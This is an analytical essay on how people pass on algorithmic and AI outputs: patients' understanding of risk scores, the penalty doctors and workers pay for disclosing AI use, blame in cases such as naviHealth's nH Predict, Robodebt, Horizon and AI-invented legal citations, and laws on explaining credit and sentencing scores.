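A patient who reads a model's output herself may misunderstand it. In one study that Walsh and colleagues reviewed, people with diabetes overestimated their risk of heart disease or stroke by a factor of two to 30. One of Benda and colleagues' patients said she would assume that anything in her portal was accurate for her. But a model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about her, for instance because her records are out of date. Some patients also feared that a high depression score could lead child protection workers to take their children. A clinician could tell them who will see the score, but they wouldn't learn that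 from a number in a portal.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which some patients were given a chatbot to use before seeing a doctor. The doctors were not told about the experiment. Those with more chatbot users among their patients reported that patients understood more and described their symptoms more clearly, but were less willing to follow advice. Patients given the chatbot also said they were less likely to follow the doctor's advice. Lower compliance is a loss only if the doctors' advice was better than what the patients did instead, and reports of compliance can't show whether it was. A chatbot also differs from a single risk score because patients can ask it what its answers mean.

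When the patient's AI and the doctor disagree, the doctor's view usually seems to prevail. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, most patients who noticed a disagreement asked for clarification or saw another doctor. When the two agreed, patients often treated the agreement as independent confirmation, but it isn't independent if the doctor consulted a similar model without saying so.

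For most results, it is probably best to let patients choose when to see the score and to offer them a prompt conversation with a clinician about it. Patients can then still receive the score directly without being left alone with a frightening number. However, this takes clinicians' time, and none of these studies compared patients who received a score directly with patients who heard the same score from a clinician.

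### What it costs a doctor to mention AI

Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, surveyed 1,185 US adults in mid-2024. The survey company Qualtrics recruited them from a panel of volunteers, with quotas for sex, education and age group. Each person read six medical scenarios. The recommendation came from a doctor alone in two scenarios, from a doctor using a risk calculator in two, and from a doctor using AI in two.

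People trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. The odds of trusting rather than distrusting the recommendation were 0.59 times as high with AI as with a calculator. If 80% of those who took a side trusted the doctor with the calculator, roughly 70% would trust the doctor with AI and 84% would trust the doctor alone. The effect on whether people said they would follow the advice was smaller. By the same arithmetic, if 80% said they would follow it with a calculator, about 77% would say so with AI.

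The survey's wording may have created part of this difference. It said that calculators "can easily explain" their predictions, while AI "cannot always explain the rules it used". In practice, calculators and AI overlap. Benda and colleagues presented a postpartum depression model to patients as AI, but its best version was a logistic regression, the same kind of formula that many risk calculators use. A doctor could truthfully call that model either a calculator or AI, and would probably keep more of the patient's trust by calling it a calculator.

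*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) found a similar penalty in an experiment that showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. The participants came from Prolific, an online research platform, with quotas based on the census. Doctors scored lower on competence, trustworthiness and empathy when the advertisement mentioned that they used AI. On a five-point scale, willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.15 when the doctor used AI for treatment, and to 3.32 even when the doctor used it only for administration. These effects are small, and doctors don't usually introduce their use of AI through advertisements.

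Clinicians can think less of a colleague's skill when the colleague uses generative AI. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, sent a survey to a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, and 276 completed it. Each read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of a doctor treating a patient with diabetes and rated the doctor's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 when the doctor used no AI, 4.99 when the doctor used generative AI only to check a decision, and 3.79 when the doctor relied mainly on it. The same clinicians thought generative AI was useful for accuracy. Volunteers from one health system may not represent doctors in general, but the random assignment makes the differences between the ratings credible.

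Most participants in the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, however, said that AI use wouldn't change their opinion of their doctor, and some said they would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with technology. They were talking about doctors they knew, whereas the doctors in the advertisements were strangers. People may also be reluctant to admit a prejudice when asked directly, while an experiment can detect it without asking.

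The penalty for disclosing AI use may disappear as AI becomes common. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found no detectable penalty in code review among professionals, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code. The medical surveys date from 2024 and early 2025, when fewer people used AI. But in a more recent survey of 524 US adults, *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 63% placed the most trust in a diagnosis that a physician made without AI.

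### Ways to hide the source

One physician told Mansi and colleagues that mentioning AI to patients would "advertise" that he or she was "no better than the computer I sit in front of". The physician wanted to keep the patient's trust, which can help treatment succeed. But a patient who doesn't know that the advice came from a model can't ask how often the model is wrong.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest a subtler way to hide reliance on AI. A doctor who adopted the model's diagnosis could say that she had made it herself and then confirmed it with AI. Colleagues can't see whether the doctor or the model reached the diagnosis first, and describing AI as a check recovered more than half of the lost points for clinical skill.

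Institutions leave out the source too. Brigden and colleagues note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, at-risk adults learned that they were in the highest-risk group, but not that an algorithm had identified them.

Some patients wouldn't mind if their doctor used AI without telling them. One man in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared AI to a plumber's tools, which he never asks about. Another patient wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. The plumber comparison works if the doctor has used the tool to reach a judgement and can defend it, but less well if the doctor is repeating the tool's output, because the patient is then relying on the tool.

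### Passing off AI work at the office

Employees have similar reasons not to disclose that they use AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person or organisation that disclosed it. Almog found that even workers who had been judged on their own use of AI rated other people lower for relying on it. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) points out that freelancers depend on clients' reviews for future work, so they may have even more to lose.

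Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) at the University of Melbourne designed and ran the largest survey on hidden use in collaboration with the professional services firm KPMG, and reported it in *Trust, Use and Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). HRD's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* reports that 57% had avoided revealing that they used AI to complete work, or had otherwise not been open about it. That percentage presumably refers to workers who used AI at all, since only 58% of employees did (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

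The 57% covers very different behaviour. It could include someone who didn't mention that AI had corrected her grammar and an analyst who sent a manager an AI forecast as his own, though only the analyst misled anyone about whose judgement they were getting.

Interviews give a better idea of what people hide and from whom. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) analysed 1,250 interviews that an AI system developed by Anthropic had conducted with workers recruited mainly through online work platforms. One software developer said his team shared AI tools openly among themselves but hid them completely from management. A medical student described checking diagnoses and treatment plans with an AI tool before presenting them to a senior doctor, and asking it questions that felt too embarrassing to ask a person. The senior doctor then hears a confident plan and can't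 tell which parts the student was unsure about. This is another example of uncertainty absorption, but here the student's own doubts are lost along with the uncertainty in the model's output.

Intermediaries can lose their role when clients discover that they use AI. The owner of a small handyman business realised that his graphic designer was using AI and suspected her of just pasting in his requests. He began wording his instructions as if he were writing to the AI himself, and thought he "ought to just skip the middleman". He never discussed it with her. If she was choosing the best of 20 designs, he might miss that help without her.

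### When colleagues notice

Recipients may also judge the sender by the quality of the work they receive. BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025 about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but does little to advance the task. Coacci (2025) reports that 40% of respondents had received some in the past month. Respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work content they received, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. Most came from colleagues at the same level, but 18% went from staff to managers, who may then base decisions on it.

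BetterUp sells services it presents as a solution to this problem, so it has an interest in a high figure. The respondents also had to guess which work came from AI, so they may have blamed AI for a colleague's own bad writing, and they would have missed AI work that was good or well disguised. One worker in Van Nuenen and colleagues' interviews removed words he wouldn't normally use from AI-written reports and sometimes considered adding a grammatical error. The survey therefore can't show how often people relay AI output, or how much of that output is poor.

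According to 404 Media's *AI 'Workslop' Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable*, people who received workslop thought the sender less creative, capable and reliable than before. This gives employees a reason to check AI output before forwarding it, but also a reason to hide that it came from AI, which may take less effort than checking it.

Asking the senders has the opposite problem, because they know what they did but may not admit it. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) said they would probably be ashamed to admit using AI tools. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people's reports of their own AI use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's. For instance, workers might say that half of their colleagues used AI, while only 30% said they used it themselves. Some of the gap could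 come from people overestimating their colleagues' use, so the true figure may lie in between.

People's answers also depend on who is asking. The developer who hid his tools from management told an AI interviewer that he had finished a day's task in 16 minutes and kept the rest of the day for himself. He probably would not have written that on a form from his employer.

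## Inquiries and court cases: who answers for a relayed output

Courts and official inquiries can order people to hand over emails, drafts and internal reports that they would not have shown an interviewer. With these records, investigators can sometimes work out what a system produced, what each person passed on and what the recipient believed. The court or inquiry may also have to decide who should answer for the result.

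### Many hands

When the man on the ward died after the nurse described his risk as "a bit raised", accountability was spread across several people. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 2014; first published in 1980). So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it.

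In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) doesn't think we should give up on individual responsibility. He holds people responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. He also rejects several common excuses, including "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excused one official, it would excuse each of the others in turn, and nobody would be responsible.

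Ignorance doesn't excuse someone who should have known better. A hospital manager couldn't have foreseen that this nurse would say "a bit raised" on this night, but she should have known that rushed nurses shorten their messages. Thompson would hold her responsible if she did nothing about it.

He also recommends describing outcomes narrowly. The nurse may bear little responsibility for the man's death, which had many causes, but she is clearly responsible for leaving out the number.

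Even so, an organisation can do more harm than the individuals involved can fairly be blamed for. Thompson therefore proposes making specific people responsible in advance for watching for flaws in how the organisation works and getting them fixed. They need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best usually depend on it.

### The person nearest the machine

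Blame can also fall too heavily on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how someone with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, while the system keeps its good reputation. The term compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted.

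Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The operators did make the accident much worse, as Elish accepts, but she objects that this account plays down the role of the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Her other examples include a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's factory-installed automatic braking was switched off while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

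Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating that it had delivered no dose, so the technician repeated the treatment. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technician also had no way of knowing that anything was wrong except from patients' complaints of pain.

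The concept of a moral crumple zone rests on a few well-known accidents in which people operated machines rather than relayed advice. A nurse can't change how the software calculates a score, but she controls what she says about it. She is in a moral crumple zone if she accurately reports a wrong score and the hospital blames her for the result, but she deserves some of the blame if she reported a score of 62% as "a bit raised". Telling these cases apart requires a record of what she said.

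### Using the system as an excuse

An intermediary can also avoid responsibility by blaming the system. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed "blaming the computer" among the main barriers to accountability. The Virginia pretrial agency did something similar when it disowned its own recommendations.

Experiments offer some evidence on whether people accept this excuse. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave participants descriptions of fatal crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the person.

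This fits Elish's concern better than Nissenbaum's, at least for drivers. But an intermediary's excuse can work without persuading anyone if the recipient can't challenge it. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT interviewed a hospital employee in Massachusetts who had asked insurers why they were refusing to pay for patients' rehabilitation. The insurers told her that the information was proprietary. The STAT investigation is reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*.

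### A discharge date from naviHealth

Their investigation concerned Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover older Americans in place of the government's traditional Medicare. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount for each member, so they can make more money by paying for less care. Several large insurers hired a company called naviHealth to manage their members' care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020.

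naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with others in a database of six million and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home. It gives a target discharge date in a six-page report.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how staff are supposed to handle this estimate. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists according to the company, deal with patients, families and nursing homes. Coordinators can approve care but can't deny it. If they can't tell whether Medicare's rules cover a longer stay, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors, called medical directors. Only these doctors can deny coverage, and the company says they do so without relying on nH Predict.

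Coordinators use the prediction to plan discharges and to help decide when to review a patient's case. This could affect coverage even if no doctor saw the estimate. Suppose a patient needs 30 days of care, and each review has a 10% chance of wrongly ending her coverage. With reviews on days 10, 17 and 24, she has a 27% chance of losing coverage too early. If the first review is on day 24, the chance is 10%. A prediction that is too short could therefore lead to more wrongful denials just by making reviews start earlier.

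In at least one case, a doctor did cite the estimate. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, entered a Wisconsin nursing home in June 2019, and nH Predict estimated she would need 16.6 days there. A naviHealth medical director mentioned this figure when asserting that she had recovered too much to still qualify for coverage. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes showed she couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom without help.

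More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed Walter for more than three weeks of care. By then she had spent her life savings. The case shows that the estimate could reach the person making the decision and appear among the reasons for it, though the doctor might have reached the same conclusion without it. It doesn't directly contradict UnitedHealth's account, because Walter had a different insurer and UnitedHealth didn't yet own naviHealth.

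### What families and nursing homes heard

Gloria Bent told a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2023 how she learned of her husband's discharge date. Her husband, Gary, moved to a nursing facility on 14 June 2022 after surgery for a brain tumour. Before the staff there had evaluated him, a naviHealth care coordinator told Bent that he would be discharged on 4 July and that her job was to find the safest place for him to live from that date.

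The date presumably came from a prediction based on similar patients, since nobody at the facility had examined Bent's husband yet. If so, the coordinator presented an estimate as a deadline. Bent couldn't have known how often such estimates were wrong or that her husband's progress might change the date.

Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents patients in Wisconsin, told STAT that her clients never see the algorithm's report. She often finds it only after filing a legal complaint. naviHealth replied that staff routinely share the findings with doctors and patients, if not the report itself. Both statements could be true, because a coordinator shares the main finding by telling a family the discharge date. The family still can't check whether the data given to nH Predict included, for instance, the fact that the patient lived alone.

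The coordinators may have had little freedom to present the date as an estimate. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, which describes STAT's series, naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and employees who didn't follow the predictions closely risked losing their jobs. For a stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. Because the target applied to the average, one patient could stay longer if another left sooner, but it still discouraged coordinators from approving extra days.

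Such a target also makes the algorithm look more accurate than it is. If staff end patients' stays on the predicted day, the predictions will look nearly perfect in the records, even if many patients went home too early.

### What the Senate found

In U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the subcommittee's majority staff examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. They found a steep rise in the share of requests for care after a hospital stay that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, initially denied:

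| Requests for advance approval | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Care in facilities after a hospital stay | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The denials in the table concern whether a patient could enter a facility, while nH Predict is best known for predicting how long a patient should stay, so they can't show whether staff were following its predictions. UnitedHealthcare was also automating other parts of its reviews at the time. When it tested one model in 2021, reviewers worked faster and denied more requests. According to the company's minutes, the extra denials came from evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. That may be right, but if the model mainly drew attention to reasons for denial, reviewers would also have wrongly denied more requests.

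A company presentation from January 2022 describes a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it suggested that the algorithm decided who could enter a facility, and nobody could establish who had written the notes. But UnitedHealth now says that coordinators have not used nH Predict in any part of these advance reviews since May 2023, the month the Senate inquiry began. This implies that they used it in some way before then.

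The subcommittee also found instructions for the staff who took requests by phone. The staff had to ask the hospital or nursing home a list of questions, and each section warned them not to guide callers or give them answers. This could stop callers from exaggerating to get a request approved. But a nurse who didn't know which details mattered might leave out something that would have qualified her patient, and the reviewer would have an incomplete description.

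At CVS, another of the insurers, a manager's email about reducing "unnecessary" referrals to doctors implied that the company would judge its success partly by how many of the referred cases the doctors denied. The subcommittee thought this could increase the pressure to deny care. Staff would have a reason to refer mainly the patients they expected a doctor to turn down, and doctors who noticed this might treat the referral itself as evidence against the patient.

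The report comes from the staff of one party, who chose which documents to quote. The denial rates are probably its most reliable evidence, because the insurers supplied them. The documents are better evidence of what managers wanted than of what a coordinator or doctor did in a particular case.

### The lawsuit so far

In 2023, families of UnitedHealthcare members sued the company, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. The plaintiffs included the estate of Gene Lokken, who had broken his leg and ankle the year before. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealthcare had told its members in writing that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

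The case therefore depends on who made the decisions rather than on whether they were medically right. Even who made them may be hard to establish. If a doctor signed a denial after reading a file a coordinator had prepared, on a date nH Predict had suggested, the families could say the algorithm decided and the company could say the doctor did.

In an *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, a magistrate judge settled a dispute over which records the company must produce. The company must hand over documents on what nH Predict was designed to do and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment. It must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors, along with the papers of its internal AI Review Board. It doesn't have to produce the algorithm's source code or data.

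This choice seems sensible for a dispute about a relayed prediction. The code could show how nH Predict calculated 16.6 days, but not whether a coordinator who approved a 20th day would get into trouble.

In May 2026, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the families until 31 December to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. These dates may slip, because in September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline by a month and asked both sides for a joint proposal on extensions. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed the same week, denies any liability.

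So far, the case fits the problem of many hands well. The coordinators can say they denied nobody's care, the doctors can say they applied Medicare's criteria, and the company can say its algorithm was only a guide. If the managers did set the 1% target, they would have the weakest excuse by Thompson's standards, because they should have known how it would affect the people under them.

### Errors issued under an official name

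The next two cases involve conventional software rather than AI, but both have progressed much further than the naviHealth lawsuit. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. When it had only a person's yearly income, it spread that income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

If someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year and then claimed benefits while out of work, this method gave her an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden 13,000 dollars while on benefits. A government agency then sent her a letter, and she had to prove that she didn't owe the money. Many people reasonably assumed that an official had checked.

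Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that the method didn't comply with the law. A royal commission's 2023 report traced what happened to this warning. Early in 2015, officials told the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, that the scheme might need new legislation. The proposal that went to the cabinet a few weeks later left this out. The commission found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the advice had changed. He rejects this finding.

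The warning had therefore reached one minister before it disappeared. The commission blamed Morrison for not asking a question he should have asked, which is much the same standard that Thompson applies to ignorance.

In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its local branches because its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing. Gareth Jenkins, an engineer at Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, gave evidence for the prosecution in several cases. In 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that Jenkins had failed to tell the courts about faults he knew of. At the public inquiry in 2024, Jenkins said that nobody had properly explained to him the duties of an expert witness.

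The branch managers were in a moral crumple zone because they were nearest the system and their contracts made them answer for losses, but they couldn't see inside it. In court, Jenkins was the intermediary. Juries couldn't examine Horizon themselves, so they heard his confidence in it instead of the faults he left out. In 2019, a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon could make accounts show shortfalls that didn't exist, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions.

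### Signing for a machine's text

Professionals who sign AI-written text find it much harder to pass on the blame. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and wrote a brief citing several court decisions that it had invented. He wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague signed the brief, but didn't check the cases. In June 2023, the judge fined both lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. Courts have since found invented citations in many hundreds of other filings.

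The colleague was an intermediary who added only his name to the brief. The court relied on that name as a sign that a lawyer had checked the contents.

Deloitte, a consulting firm, had a similar problem in 2025 with a report it had written for Australia's employment department at a price of about 440,000 Australian dollars. A university researcher noticed that the report cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a judgment in a Robodebt case. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and refunded part of the fee. The department said the recommendations were unaffected, but readers of the first version couldn't tell which parts a consultant had checked.

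### What made it possible to assign blame

The lawyers were quickly held responsible because anyone could look up the cases they had cited, and the signature showed who had vouched for the citations. Branch managers had a much harder time showing that Horizon was wrong, because the evidence was in Fujitsu's records of known faults, which they couldn't see. Those records became central to the 2019 judgment. The Robodebt commission could compare the advice to the minister with the later cabinet proposal and see where the warning had been left out.

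In each of these cases, investigators had at least two versions of the message or could check it against something else. With naviHealth, Walter's file contained both the prediction and the doctor's use of it. Gloria Bent's own account may be the only record of what the coordinator told her. The final decisions are on file in both cases, but a denial letter doesn't show whether a coordinator had treated the predicted date as a guess or an order.

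A predicted discharge date is also harder to prove wrong than a court citation. A patient who goes home on day 17 and falls might have fallen after a longer stay too. The families may need to compare many patients to show that the predictions did harm, which is one reason it matters whether they can sue as a group.

Even with good records, investigators may decide not to blame anyone. The commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to name individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson argues that the omission made the report less useful, because readers couldn't tell personal mistakes from flaws in the organisation.

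Inquiries and lawsuits also nearly always start with a failure. If a coordinator had told a family that the predicted date was only an estimate and then approved another ten days, nobody would have sued. The cases therefore can't show how often intermediaries correct a bad prediction.

Appeals against denials have the same limitation. At the hearing where Bent spoke, Jeannie Fuglesten Biniek of the health policy organisation KFF testified that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied about two million requests for advance approval in 2021. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11% of these denials, and the insurers reversed more than 80% of the ones they reconsidered. These reversals made up about 9% of all denials. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases, but some of those who didn't may have been too ill to try.

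## What the law requires of people who pass on a score

Courts and inquiries usually examine a relayed output after it has done harm. Some laws try to control relaying in advance, for example by specifying what a report to a judge must contain or who must give a customer an explanation. There is much less evidence on whether these rules change what people pass on.

### When the score is already a decision

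The German company SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks and other clients. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

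Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, organisations generally can't rely on automated processing alone to make a decision that significantly affects someone. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 didn't apply to it because a score isn't a decision.

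The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the consumer's score is too low.

The CJEU wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score's logic, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't have the information. OQ could have asked both and still not received an explanation. The ruling puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA because it knows how the score works.

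But the test depends on how the recipient behaves, which SCHUFA doesn't control, so the same score could be a decision when sent to one bank and only information when sent to another. A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a bank relies on the score, because a loan officer who reads about the same debts in the file may independently reach the same conclusion. Comparing applicants just below and just above the cut-off would provide better evidence. If their finances were nearly identical but the bank refused 90% of those below and 30% of those above, the score would probably explain most of the difference.

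### What the person scored can ask for

A company can also give a false account of its own score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, she received information showing that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

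An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the customer should receive her data, the formula, the value she was given for each factor and the ranges of data that counted as equivalent. The expert also thought the company should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how much different data would have changed the result.

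Suppose the pass mark is 500, the customer scores 480, and each year at the same address adds 10 points. The company could tell her that two more years at her address would have been enough to pass. She could understand this explanation, but it wouldn't reveal an unpaid bill that the company had recorded by mistake. She could find that mistake by using her separate right to a copy of her data, but she still couldn't tell whether the company had described its procedure honestly.

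If the company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. At least one outsider can therefore compare the explanation with the system. This safeguard helps only customers who persist. The customer in this case was still waiting for a proper explanation more than five years after an Austrian court ruled in her favour.

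### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States have to choose what they tell a customer. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it isn't enough to tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

The regulation's official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so a lender whose model uses hundreds of variables must leave most of them out. The commentary accepts at least two ways of choosing. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods give different answers:

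| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Payment history | 15 | 40 | 42 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant lost 25 points on payment history and 10 on income. Compared with all applicants, she lost 27 on payment history and 30 on income. If the lender gave only the main reason, it could truthfully name either payment history or income, and she might try to improve the wrong one before applying again.

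In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that lenders must give specific reasons even if their models are too complex to explain easily. The bureau can withdraw its guidance, as it did with dozens of documents in 2025, but lenders would still have to give reasons because the act and the regulation require it.

Reasons can also expose altered inputs. An applicant who is told that her income was too low may realise that the loan officer entered the wrong figure. But this check works only when a loan is refused. The officers at the European bank changed figures to get loans approved, and a customer who gets her loan receives no list of reasons and has little cause to complain.

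### Warnings in a report to the judge

When a score goes to a judge, the law can prescribe the words that accompany it. In Wisconsin, a pre-sentence report may include scores from COMPAS, commercial software that predicts reoffending. Eric Loomis, whose report rated him as high risk, objected that he couldn't examine how the software had reached its scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court rejected his appeal but required reports with COMPAS scores to warn judges that:

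- the company treats the way it calculates the scores as a trade secret;
- the scores describe groups of people with similar characteristics, not a particular individual;
- the software compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates members of minorities as high risk;
- its developers designed it for decisions about treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

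The court also said judges can't use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The judge in Loomis's case said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. He may have been right, but it is hard for anyone who has seen a high score to know what they would have thought without it.

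The warnings give a judge reasons to doubt the score but don't indicate how much to adjust it. If the software overstated a defendant's risk by ten percentage points, a judge who read that some studies "have raised questions" wouldn't know to subtract ten. The same warnings accompany every score, so they can't help a judge tell a reliable score from an unreliable one, any more than the HIV counsellors' standard answer could help their clients.

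The court had little research to draw on. *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) notes how little work had been done on conveying risk scores to people in criminal justice. It reports an experiment with 200 practitioners, including 24 judges, run while Pennsylvania was still considering showing judges a full risk score. Participants read summaries of six real cases, estimated each person's chance of being arrested again within three years, saw a risk score and then estimated again. Some saw only the total score, while others also saw some or all of the points that made it up.

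Participants preferred the full breakdown and found it easier to understand, but the amount of detail made no difference to their estimates. The groups averaged fewer than 70 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

The score had only a modest influence. In the case where it had the most influence, participants first estimated the risk of another arrest at 64%, then lowered their estimate to 50% after seeing the tool's figure of 26%, moving about a third of the way toward it. Across all the cases, they changed 45% of their estimates. The summaries had already given them most of the information behind the score, so they may have thought it added little.

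Ruback and colleagues suggest that reminding decision-makers of such tools' limitations, as the Wisconsin warnings do, might be worthwhile, but they didn't test this. If judges already give a score little weight, a list of warnings could lead them to ignore it altogether, which would be an improvement only if the score made their decisions worse.

### Scores that judges may ignore

Virginia's courts use a risk score at sentencing, separate from the one the state's pretrial officers use. It covers people convicted of certain drug and property crimes for whom the state's guidelines recommend prison or jail. If the person's score is low enough, the form recommends an alternative such as probation or treatment. Among drug offenders, 12% of those rated lower risk committed another felony and were convicted of it within three years, compared with 44% of the others.

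Judges don't have to follow the recommendation or explain why they haven't. The state's records for the 2016 fiscal year show how often they chose an alternative sentence:

| What the form showed | People | Alternative sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, alternative recommended | 3,396 | 42% |
| Higher risk, no alternative recommended | About 4,020 | 23% |
| No form on record | About 1,030 | 40% |

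The 19-point difference between the first two groups doesn't show how much the score influenced judges, because they could also see the person's criminal record. People without a form (last row) received alternatives almost as often as those with a low score, so a missing score doesn't seem to have counted against them, as it can at pretrial hearings. But court staff may have skipped the form mainly when everyone already agreed on an alternative.

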